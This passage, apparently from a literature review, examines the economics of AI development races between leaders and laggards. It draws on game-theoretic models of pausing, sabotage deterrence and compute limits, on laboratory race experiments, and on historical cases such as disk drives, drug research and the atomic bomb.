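The argument can be put in numbers using the payoffs from Armstrong and colleagues' model: 1 for winning, 1 − e for losing to a safe winner and 0 for a disaster. Suppose that a hurried winner avoids disaster 80% of the time and a leader that pauses avoids it 90% of the time. Let w be the laggard's chance of winning if it races. Racing is then worth

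0.8(1 − e + we)

to the laggard. Stopping is worth 0.9(1 − e), provided that the leader responds by pausing. Stopping is better when

w < (1 − e)/(8e).

The laggard should stop if its chance of winning is below 12.5% at an enmity of 0.5, or below about 1.4% at an enmity of 0.9. If it regards the leader's victory as no better than a disaster, it should never stop.

The leader has to consider whether the laggard might start again. At an enmity of 0.5, pausing is worthwhile for the leader if the laggard has less than a 20% chance of using the pause to overtake it. This limit assumes that an overtaking laggard would also be in a hurry. The leader therefore needs to know that the laggard has really stopped, and needs enough of a lead to respond if the laggard resumes.

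These conditions are hard to meet. A laggard that isn't far behind could still win by luck. Finishing second may also be valuable, because if progress is gradual, a country might be able to defend itself with a slightly inferior AI. The laggard would then be giving up much more than a small chance of victory.

If the laggard stops, the leader might keep racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that can never be caught keeps racing at intermediate levels of danger. A laggard that stops may therefore remove the leader's reason to bargain. This is less of a problem if the leader cares about the harm to society or only wants to win safely.

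Even a willing leader may achieve little by pausing. A few months may be far too short to make a dangerous system safe, and progress may be so abrupt that neither side recognizes the right moment to stop. If there are several laggards, all of them would have to stop, since any one that continued could keep the leader rushing.

It is also hard to convince a laggard that it has lost. The leader would benefit from exaggerating its lead, so the laggard has reason to distrust anything the leader says. The leader could race harder to make the lead unmistakable, but if the laggard still didn't stop, the race would be more dangerous than before. Pausing therefore makes most sense for a laggard that can already see it has lost. But pausing also leaves the leader with enormous power, which may worry the laggard as much as an accident would.

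### Threatening sabotage

A laggard that can neither win nor accept the leader's victory might threaten to stop the leader by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States have little reason to try to build an AI that would let them dominate others, because they know their rivals can disable the project. Rivals could use covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical strikes on facilities.

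The threat makes being ahead less valuable, so it could slow the leader even if the laggard doesn't catch up. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe MAIM as a form of deterrence that may soon exist because AI projects are vulnerable, and they propose ways to make it stable. They deny that they are advocating attacks.

A laggard's decision to attack depends on what it expects the leader to do with its advantage. Suppose the laggard would lose 100 if the leader dominated it and 30 if it launched a preventive attack. It attacks if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the leader would dominate it. If the laggard could catch up soon after the leader's breakthrough, it might lose only 25 from being dominated, which is less than it would lose by attacking, so it would have no reason to attack.

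*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts signaling games by the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell to the leader's side of this problem. A state nearing a decisive advantage sends a signal about its intentions, and its rival decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If the rival does not, the leader then decides whether to exploit its position. A promise alone would not convince the rival, because a state that planned to dominate it would make the same promise. A convincing signal has to be more damaging for such a state to send than for one that intends to hold back.

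Critics doubt that the threat would be reliable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that large, state-backed projects may become very resistant to cyberattacks, and that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly hard. It concludes that deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A laggard that carried out such a strike would risk war.

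The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. A country with nuclear-armed submarines doesn't need to strike first because it can retaliate after an attack, but a laggard that relies on sabotage has to act before the leader finishes. The laggard therefore needs good information about the leader's progress, and a false alarm could start the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent.

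Sabotage may also happen routinely, without deterring anyone. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the rivalry between the United States and China as a game. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in the single-round version the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Adding repeated rounds, decisive "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable, even though repetition often helps players cooperate. This result is much gloomier than the one MAIM depends on.

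In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose resilience as an alternative to an all-out race. They worry about the belief that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A country that could ride out its rival's breakthrough would have less to fear from finishing second, and so less reason to race or attack.

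### When rival states would both hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) also centers on how much a state would lose by finishing second. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other adopts it later and receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives.

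Suppose that one country keeps to the baseline pace. By accelerating, the other raises its chance of winning from one half to 1 − x, so it gains

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

and pays c. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.3, the gain is 16. If c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up 10 worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

If c is 20, neither country wants to accelerate alone, and mutual restraint is stable. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do so too, because it will bear the cost either way and can at least restore its even chance of winning. The countries therefore need to trust each other even when restraint is in both their interests.

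Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. A cheater then gains an advantage only if AGI arrives before its rival can respond. If the two paces bring the same returns in the meantime, restraint holds when

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B),

where 1 − p is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With the numbers above and c at 10, restraint holds as long as that chance is below 62.5%. At a 5% chance per round, a cost of just 0.8 would be enough.

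Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China are effectively in a prisoner's dilemma if both think that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. In their repeated game, however, restraint is possible in many of these cases, provided that each country notices quickly when the other speeds up. The danger is greatest near the end, when a single round might decide the race. Restraint is also easier if the baseline pace yields high returns before AGI, and harder if a country can profit in that period by accelerating alone.

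The countries in this model are identical, so there is no leader or laggard. The model accounts for catching up only through B, the payoff from finishing second. If the loser could quickly copy the winner's AGI, B might be 80 instead of 20, and the gain from accelerating would fall from 16 to 4. A cost of 10 would then be enough to make restraint stable even in a single round. Easy catch-up after AGI therefore favors cooperation, but a laggard that has a chance to overtake before AGI may be tempted to cheat.

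*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the claim that a prisoner's dilemma explains why developers don't stop until they know AI is safe. The essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". In Abraham and colleagues' terms, his pessimism makes sense if A is far larger than B and AGI could arrive before a rival responds to cheating. If either condition fails, a treaty looks much more feasible.

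The time available for a response may also change while an agreement is in force, so a deal that is stable today could fail later if more computing power lets a cheater finish sooner. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies verified restraint between countries whose computing power keeps growing, and bases one country's window for responding on a calculation of how long catching up would take. The analysis doesn't cover repeated renewals or renegotiation.

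### Limiting the resources for AI

Governments can also limit the computing power available to AI developers, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this doesn't always improve safety. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" if they succeed. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed.

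Above a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that builds it, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public-policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. States in Tan's model deploy AGI at an expected loss for much the same reason.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same critical number. When there are few firms, they can use the extra resources to improve safety as well as speed, so the risk of doom falls, but when there are many, the risk rises. A limit on computing power therefore delays AGI in either case, but with few firms it may make AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of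 competitors with support for those that remain.

The model is static, and its result about resources applies to those that every firm has, so it can't show what happens when a government restricts only the laggard.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) examine the price of computing power in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* and reach a similarly mixed conclusion. Developers use computing power for both performance and safety, and higher performance makes a system harder to keep safe. If safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, the outcome depends on θ, which measures how strongly performance reduces safety.

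More expensive computing power makes AI safer only when θ is above 1. If a higher price leads a developer to halve the computing power it uses for both performance and safety research, its safety rises by 41% when θ is 2, because the loss of performance raises safety by more than the loss of safety research lowers it. When θ is 0.5, its safety falls by 16%.

Jensen and colleagues also vary the price of computing power for just one of two developers. Unless θ is fairly low, lowering that price at first reduces overall safety. As the price approaches zero, however, a safe outcome becomes almost certain. The effect of a subsidy can also depend on which developer receives it. A restriction on the laggard could therefore help or harm safety, depending on its size and how far apart the developers already are.

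Restrictions can also make a deal more or less likely. In Stafford and Trager's main example, a restriction that widened the gap from 2 to 3 would end the leader's interest in sharing, and the laggard would keep racing for the everyday benefits. Widening the gap from 1 to 2 would instead make a deal possible. Stafford and Trager also point out that limiting the spread of a technology preserves its value as a reward for restraint, so restrictions can give the leader something to trade. To use them this way, the leader must be willing to lift some of them when the laggard agrees to hold back.

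## Laboratory experiments on being ahead and behind

Race models assume that competitors work out their best move. Economists have tested some of the models' predictions by paying people to compete in simplified races, where the experimenters set the prize, the costs and sometimes the size of the gap between competitors. Most of these experiments are about research effort in patent races. In one from 2026, players choose between safe and unsafe development.

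### Effort in patent races

Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment*, found only limited support for Harris and Vickers's model, in which leaders work harder than laggards. Leaders didn't invest more than laggards who were fairly close behind, and the race didn't turn into a near-monopoly as the gap widened. Level competitors invested more near the end, but players generally invested more as they progressed, so the model's explanation may be wrong.

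Similar predictions were more accurate in an experiment reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025). The race resembles Fudenberg and colleagues' model with a monitoring lag. Two players race to 16 knowledge points. In each round they invest 0, 1 or 2 points, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units of laboratory money, and the winner gets 20 units, worth five Canadian dollars. If both invest, each gains an extra point from the other's research. As in the original model, the theory predicts that players who are level will invest as much as they can and that a player two or more points behind will quit.

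The 94 participants played 470 races, some starting from 0 points and some from 8, with head starts of nothing, two or four points. Their average investment per round depended on their position at the time:

| Position | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |

The order matches the theory's prediction, but players who were behind kept investing when they should have quit. Persisting did them little good, since players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Players who started level didn't always both invest fully. The 94 races that began level should have ended in ties, but only 50 of all 470 races did. Play moved closer to the equilibrium in the second half of each session, so some of the early persistence may have been due to inexperience.

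Kassab and Xie assigned the head starts, and each participant took a turn in both positions, so the leaders' success can't be due to more competitive people getting ahead.

Other experiments also suggest that an early lead tends to last. In *Self-Reinforcing Market Dominance*, Halbheer, Fehr and colleagues (2008) gave some players lower production costs than others and let them all invest in reducing their costs further. The initial advantages were self-reinforcing, and players invested more than the equilibrium amount in a pattern that strengthened this effect. In *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes to the rules of these races determine whether competition continues or one player becomes entrenched as leader. Participants reacted much less to the rules than the theory predicts,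 and most races drifted towards entrenched leadership.

In the 2008 working paper on the same experiment, Breitmoser and colleagues reported that investment was highest when rivals were close. They could largely explain this with quantal response, which keeps the logic of a Markov perfect equilibrium but lets players make mistakes, with mistakes less likely the more they lower the player's payoff. This explanation does not assume that people enjoy beating a close rival.

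A laggard's effort also depends on what it would gain by catching up. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Aghion and colleagues (2018) in which stronger competition made level firms invest more and laggards invest less. In the experiment, stronger competition meant lower profits for level firms, so they had more to gain by getting ahead, and laggards had less to gain by catching up.

According to Kassab and Xie, a patent-race experiment by Silipo (2005) let players choose between joint and independent research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started unequal, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. This fits the worry that agreements between AI developers would fail close to a decisive breakthrough. The evidence is indirect, though, because the players agreed to do research together and none had to slow down.

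### Risk-taking by contestants who are behind

None of these races let a player who was behind take a gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) summarises earlier experiments on contests more generally that do. People often take more risk when doing so improves their standing relative to others, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the reward. These tendencies vary with the rules of the contest, a person's current rank and whether they won or lost before. However, most of these experiments lack the trade-off that matters for AI, in which taking risks speeds a player's progress but the risk builds up over the race.

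### Safe and unsafe strategies

Fernández Domingos and Han built their experiment on an earlier model of the AI race, from Han, Pereira and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019). That model uses evolutionary game theory, so developers tend to copy whichever strategies are earning more rather than calculate an equilibrium.

Two developers must complete W steps to win a prize, B. Safe development costs extra and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe development avoids that cost and proceeds at a higher speed, s. The developers also share a smaller benefit in every round. A developer that is always unsafe loses everything with probability p, and one that is unsafe half the time faces half that risk.

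A developer can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's previous move. None of these strategies depends directly on who is ahead.

In a short race the prize outweighs the benefits along the way, and the conditions for safety are easy to derive. Two safe developers split the prize after W rounds, so each earns B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. They therefore do worse than two safe ones when

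s(1 − p) < 1, which gives p > 1 − 1/s.

That doesn't mean safe development will spread. A safe developer gets none of the prize when it meets an unsafe rival, which takes all of it in W/s rounds. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet either type. Being safe then pays better on average only if

1/2 > (1 − p)(s + s/2), which gives p > 1 − 1/(3s).

At a speed of 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and the developers earn more from it. Above 78%, safe development spreads. Between the thresholds, the developers face a dilemma in which unsafe development spreads even though both would be better off developing safely. With more than two developers, the dilemma covers a wider range because a single unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones.

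Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000, which is worth 100 per round in a race of 100 steps but only 0.01 per round in a race of a million. The benefit shared in each round is 4, so in a long race it matters far more than the prize, and safe or conditionally safe strategies do much better. If nobody monitors the developers, conditionally safe play beats constant unsafe play once the risk exceeds about 25%, even though two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones up to a risk of 50%. This is partly because, in the model's payoffs, a developer that only copies an unsafe rival bears no risk.

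Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. This advice depends on their measure of welfare, the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to anyone outside the race.

Some models of AI races assume that each developer is equally likely to compete with any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated developers who compete only with their neighbors in a network. Unsafe development became much less common when a few developers had many rivals and most had few. When everyone had the same number of rivals, the network made almost no difference.

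### A race played for two pounds

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, each participant played a company in a technology race against one other person. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which made the average length nine rounds. Whoever was ahead when the race ended won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

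Players also earned a little in each round. Each got 1 unit if both chose the safe move and 2 if both chose the unsafe move. If only one player chose the unsafe move, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. An unsafe move therefore paid 1.4 units more than a safe one, whatever the rival did.

Each player had their own risk of a setback, equal to the share of their moves that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Only a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. After every round, players could see both sides' moves, progress and accumulated risk.

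For players who never vary their moves, the expected earnings are:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher risk levels, both players do far better if both are safe. But a lead of half a step is enough to win, so a player facing a safe rival needs only one unsafe move. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that move raises the chance of a setback to just under 7% and increases expected earnings from 59 to about 103. With a maximum risk of 90%, expected earnings would still be about 99.

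### The planned tests

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. They had predicted that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people with a taste for risk would behave differently in the race.

From the second round on, players in both the 60% and 90% risk groups made unsafe moves 56% of the time. The earlier model predicted a clear difference, because its thresholds put a 60% risk in the dilemma zone and a 90% risk in the safe zone. A separate task had measured each player's taste for risk by offering six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice of gamble didn't predict unsafe moves.

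The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as the original model predicted. Players in this group made unsafe moves 64% of the time, significantly more than in the other groups. (One figure caption in the paper states this result backwards.) But the three groups took part at different times and differed in makeup. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. Once the analysis adjusts for nationality and other characteristics, the difference between the groups is no longer significant.

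### The rival's last move and the size of the lead

Fernández Domingos and Han based the title's claim about falling behind on exploratory analyses, which they ran after the planned tests had failed. They used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants to see what predicted unsafe moves from the second round on.

In the main analyses, the rival's previous move was the strongest predictor of whether a player made an unsafe move. If a player had a 50% chance of making an unsafe move after the rival made a safe one, that chance would rise to about 70% after the rival made an unsafe one. Players who had been unsafe in the first round also tended to be unsafe later, though this relationship was weaker.

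The effect of position is much less certain. In one full version of the analysis, a bigger lead makes an unsafe move less likely after a round in which both players were safe, with a p-value of 0.048, just inside the usual limit of 0.05. Without the player's first-round choice in the analysis, the p-value is 0.113. The effect also changes direction with the player's own last move. The coefficients of the first version imply the following for a player whose chance of an unsafe move would otherwise be 50%:

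| Moves in the last round | Chance of an unsafe move with one more step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | 43% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 48% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 54% |
| Both unsafe | 55% |

Players who had just played safe became more cautious with a bigger lead, while those who had just played unsafe became slightly less cautious. When the two groups are combined, a lead is associated with slightly more unsafe play, but that result isn't significant either.

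Even the evidence for the rival's influence is weaker than it looks. Its p-value is 0.057 in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs. In that analysis, the player's own last move is the strongest predictor, and an unsafe move makes another one less likely. Some pairs were probably more reckless than others throughout. If so, the rival's last move partly reflects how reckless the pair was.

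The experiment may nevertheless understate how strongly people react to falling behind. Unlike Kassab and Xie, the researchers didn't assign anyone a head start, so players could only get ahead by making more unsafe moves than their rivals. The leaders therefore included many people who were inclined to be unsafe anyway, which could hide a tendency to take more risk when behind. The estimates are consistent with this, since the estimated effect of a lead in making players more cautious becomes a little stronger once the analysis includes each player's first move. Assigning head starts at random would settle whether the experiment understates the reaction to falling behind.

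Winners were more unsafe on average than losers, which seems to contradict the claim about laggards. It follows from the rules, however. All moves advance a player by at least one step, and only unsafe moves add the extra half, so the winner is always the player who made more of them. A five-round race shows how a reckless laggard can still be the less reckless player overall:

| Round | Player A | Player B | Position afterwards |
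|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | A ahead |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | Level |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | A ahead |
| 4 | Safe | Unsafe | Level |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | A wins |

A made only safe moves when it was ahead and B made only unsafe moves when it was behind, but A still made more unsafe moves in total, three to B's two.

The same race would result if both players simply copied each other's last move, so an observer cannot tell from a sequence like this one whether B was trying to catch up or retaliating against A.

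### Adding a strategy that starts unsafe

Many participants started with an unsafe move and then seemed to respond to their rival, which the earlier model didn't allow for. To explain this, Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth strategy, "Conditionally Antisocial Safe", which makes an unsafe move in the first round and then copies the rival, as player A does above.

With this strategy available, always being safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can win with a single unsafe move. At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, the equilibrium strategies are to be unsafe throughout or to start unsafe and then copy the other player. Two players using these strategies make only unsafe moves.

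At 90%, the only equilibrium strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival. Against a rival that is always unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind for the whole race and loses, but keeps about 17 units from the individual rounds. This is better than being unsafe from the start, which would bring a tie but only a 10% chance of keeping the winnings, worth about 7 units.

The participants' behavior changed far less than this. If developers in the model reliably copy more successful strategies, they make almost no unsafe moves at a maximum risk of 90%, but the participants still made them more than half the time. The model fits the data best when developers barely respond to earnings. With the best-fitting settings, a developer comparing two strategies whose earnings differ by 20 units switches to the better one only 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

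The model shows that copying could produce results like these, but it is weak evidence that it actually did so, because the researchers designed the model after seeing the data and fitted it to typical behavior in only three groups.

### Private risk and small stakes

The rules gave laggards a reason to be unsafe. A player who was sure to lose faced no risk of a setback, so each unsafe move simply added 1.4 units. A leader in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60% had about 110 units at stake, and each unsafe move raised the chance of losing them by nearly 7 percentage points. That was an expected loss of about 7 units for the same gain of 1.4. A player who cared only about money, and had no particular fear of falling behind, would therefore tend to be safe with a secure lead and unsafe when hopelessly behind.

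A reckless AI developer could cause a disaster even if it never caught up. In the experiment, a laggard's unsafe moves could lead to a setback only if they worked, and the setback hurt only the laggard, not its rival or anyone outside the race. The results therefore don't show whether people who are behind would endanger others to catch up. In the 2019 model, making the rivals share a setback leaves the conclusions about short races unchanged, but actual players might be more or less careful with other people's money than with their own.

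Losing was also nearly as bad as a setback. A successful winner of a nine-round race had 110 units or more, while a loser kept at most about 17 and a winner who suffered a setback kept nothing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this corresponds to an enmity of roughly 0.9. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe expect a moderately distant laggard to gamble when enmity is high, so the experiment tested their prediction under conditions that favored it. A smaller prize for winning might produce less unsafe play.

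The participants were individuals recruited online, who played for about £2 on top of a fixed fee of £2. A company, by contrast, has managers who can overrule each other, a reputation to protect and regulators to answer to, and a government has far more to lose than a company or an individual participant. The races were also over within about 20 minutes, so a player who fell behind had no time to catch up by building up their abilities instead of taking risks.

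## Catching up in earlier technology races

Unlike players in a 20-minute experiment, companies and governments in real races have years to hire people, build laboratories and copy each other. But nobody assigns real competitors their positions at random, so those who fall behind may differ from the leaders in other ways. Studies of finished races are therefore better at showing what laggards did than why.

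### Disk drives

*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) studies racing among makers of hard disk drives. These firms compete to fit more data onto a given area of disk, so it is fairly easy to see who is ahead and by how much. Lerner found that firms trailing the leader innovated more than the leader did, even after he controlled for technological opportunity, access to finance and the turnover of firms. The pattern was weaker when firms made drives for their own use or when there were many entrants. Competitors have less reason to react to each other in those cases, which supports the view that rivalry was at least part of the cause.

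Lerner's result matches a model by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, in which a leader has less to gain from a new product because it partly replaces the leader's own sales. Suppose the best drive earns its maker 60 a year, a laggard earns 10, and a better drive would earn 100. Inventing the better drive is worth 40 to the leader and 90 to the laggard. The leader's incentive is weaker only if it is uncertain whether the laggard will invent the drive. If the laggard were sure to invent it unless the leader did so first, the leader would earn 100 by inventing it and 10 otherwise, so its incentive would also be 90.

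Igami, an economist at Yale, estimated how much this reluctance mattered among disk drive makers between 1981 and 1998. Established firms could innovate at lower cost than entrants and had strong reasons to preempt them, but they still innovated later. The wish to protect existing products explained at least 51% of the delay, which is the best evidence here that leaders relax.

The size of the gap also mattered. *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (Franco and Filson, 2000) cites Lerner's finding that laggards close behind the leaders tended to catch up in the 1970s and 1980s, while more distant ones were more likely to leave the industry. This fits the prediction that a large enough gap makes a laggard quit, but it doesn't prove it, since a firm with outdated drives may simply run out of customers.

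Some challengers started with the leaders' knowledge. Franco and Filson cite a count in which former employees of existing disk drive firms founded about 40 new ones over 20 years, roughly a quarter of all entrants. One company, Shugart, had seven such descendants. Six were still operating in 1991, including the four largest firms in the American market for drives sold to computer makers.

Laggards did less well in computer network equipment. *An empirical study of technological leadership and persistence in product innovation* (Fontana, Moriniello and Vezzulli, 2013), a conference draft, examined 1,818 products from 265 firms in the 1990s. The closer a firm was to the technological frontier, the more likely it was to bring out another new product in the next period. Leaders in one type of equipment could also move into a related type, while laggards had to innovate at the cheaper end of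 the market. The draft counts any new product, including small variations, so it doesn't directly contradict Lerner, but it does show that leaders kept bringing out new products.

Evidence from patents also suggests that leaders have an advantage. Thompson and Kuhn found that patent races are common, particularly in information technology, and that winning one causes a firm to do more follow-on research.

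Leaders who drive their rivals out by investing early are harder to find. Gilbert, a co-author of the 1983 paper on ε-preemption, reviewed the evidence in 2006 and concluded that empirical tests generally don't support effective preemption by incumbents. In Germany, for example, new entrants outspent incumbents on research, while incumbents spent more on licensing other firms' technology. Buying a license is a surer way to keep an invention from a rival than trying to invent it first. Gilbert added that the preemption models rely on particular assumptions and don't carry over to many other reasonable market settings.

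### Drug research

Economics textbooks often explain racing with the example of two drug companies chasing the same patent. In *Racing To Invest?* (1994), Cockburn and Henderson checked whether real drug companies behave this way. Ten large firms gave them confidential records covering more than 17 years, broken down by research program, such as the search for one class of blood-pressure drug. Cockburn later described the study in *Risk and Return* (1999), published by the British Office of Health Economics. Five of the firms were American and five were European, and together they did about a quarter of the world's drug research.

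If firms race, they should spend more on a program when their rivals do. But a scientific discovery could prompt them all to spend more even if they ignored each other. To allow for this, Cockburn and Henderson tracked events such as the publication of each year's 100 most cited papers in the life sciences. Spending levels were very weakly correlated across firms, and that correlation didn't hold up once the researchers accounted for technological opportunity. Changes in spending weren't correlated at all. Almost the only thing that predicted a firm's spending on a program was what it had spent the year before.

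A firm whose competitors were 10% more productive than average, measured in important patents per research dollar, was itself about 2% more productive than average. Cockburn and Henderson take this as evidence that firms learned from each other's results. In a winner-take-all race, a firm should instead do worse when its rivals do well, because their success leaves less for it to discover.

Leaders in drug research therefore don't seem to speed up when rivals approach. But Cockburn acknowledges that spending would also be uncorrelated if laggards had already given up, as under ε-preemption, so the test can't determine whether the race was already over or the firms never raced.

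Drug research also offers more than one prize. The American company Squibb patented the first pill in a class called ACE inhibitors in 1977, and at least 11 similar drugs followed. A laggard that can still sell a later drug has little reason to panic or quit. The study covers only drug discovery, and firms may behave differently during clinical trials, where haste could also harm patients.

### The race against a German bomb

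States raced to build the atomic bomb, and the Americans misjudged the gap between themselves and Germany from the start. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would use it to build a weapon, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. Roosevelt approved an atomic program in October 1941.

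In 1942, German officials concluded that an atomic bomb would take too long to affect the war, and they kept their research small. The Americans didn't know this and spent more than two years racing a rival that had effectively dropped out. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg, which showed that Germany had no working reactor and was nowhere near a bomb.

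The Americans pressed on with their project after discovering they had no rival, although a leader in that position can slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, around the end of 1944 because the German threat had gone. Very few of his colleagues did the same. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb in July. That month, 70 scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use it unless Japan had first refused to surrender.

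This is poor evidence against the models, because Germany's failure didn't remove the other reasons to hurry. In the monitoring-lag model, a firm without a rival gains nothing from speed, but the United States was still fighting Japan, had already paid for most of the work and was close to finishing. Rotblat also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. If Rotblat remembered correctly, Groves already saw the Soviet Union as a rival months before Germany turned out to pose no threat.

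Germany gave up on building an atomic bomb because it seemed too slow and expensive to be useful in the war, not because Germany saw that it was behind. After the war, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. The transcripts, declassified in 1992, show that many of them at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. Germany was therefore not preempted, since preemption works only on a laggard that knows about the leader.

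The hurry also weakened American security. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a forum essay based on historical studies and decrypted Soviet cables, says that the Manhattan Project needed the best scientists and couldn't be choosy about their loyalties. Two agencies that were hostile to each other shared the job of catching spies, and Groves worried more about Congress discovering the budget than about espionage. The rush to beat Germany, which had dropped out of the race, made it easier for the Soviet Union to catch up.

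### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet Union had a small atomic bomb program during the war, which Stalin greatly expanded after Hiroshima. It tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after the first American test. In July 1949, the CIA had estimated that the most likely date was mid-1953.

The first Soviet atomic bomb was a copy of the American plutonium design. Soviet spies, who made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's workforce, delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them independently supplied the design, which reassured the Soviets that it wasn't American disinformation. The United States also made much information public in the Smyth Report, an official account of the project published in August 1945. The Soviets used it as a checklist and as a textbook for thousands of engineers.

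The stolen design was especially useful because the Western Allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore. The simplest kind of bomb needs large amounts of the rare isotope uranium-235, which would have been slow and expensive to extract from the poorer Soviet ore. The Soviets could make plutonium from that ore, but a plutonium bomb is much harder to design. The spies gave them a design for one, which undermined the Allies' attempt to control uranium.

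Historians disagree about how much time spying saved the Soviet Union. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. It already had strong physicists, chemists and engineers, which is why it could make good use of what the spies sent. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), considers it an open question whether the Soviets saved any time, because they checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he accepts that the data greatly reduced their uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* favors an estimate of two to three years saved, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but regards Holloway's figure as an informed guess. On any of these views, the Soviet Union would probably have caught up within about seven years of the first American test even without spying.

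The Soviet Union sped up its atomic bomb program after the United States built the first bomb in 1945, because the second country to get the bomb could deter an attack almost as well as the first. In a patent-race model with a single prize, the Soviet Union would have given up at that point because the United States had already won. In this respect the case is closer to the drug industry, where coming second can still be worthwhile, than to a contest for one patent.

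The evidence on whether laggards gamble is mixed. From 1949 to 1956, the Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak dumped highly radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villages downstream used for drinking water. The Soviet Union may have cut corners on safety because it was behind, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the United States, which was ahead, also released radioactive material into the air and the Columbia River from its plutonium plant at Hanford. Stalin chose to copy the American path to the bomb because he thought it the "fastest" and the "most reliable". Unlike the laggards in most race models, a laggard that can copy a tested design doesn't have to choose between speed and reliability.

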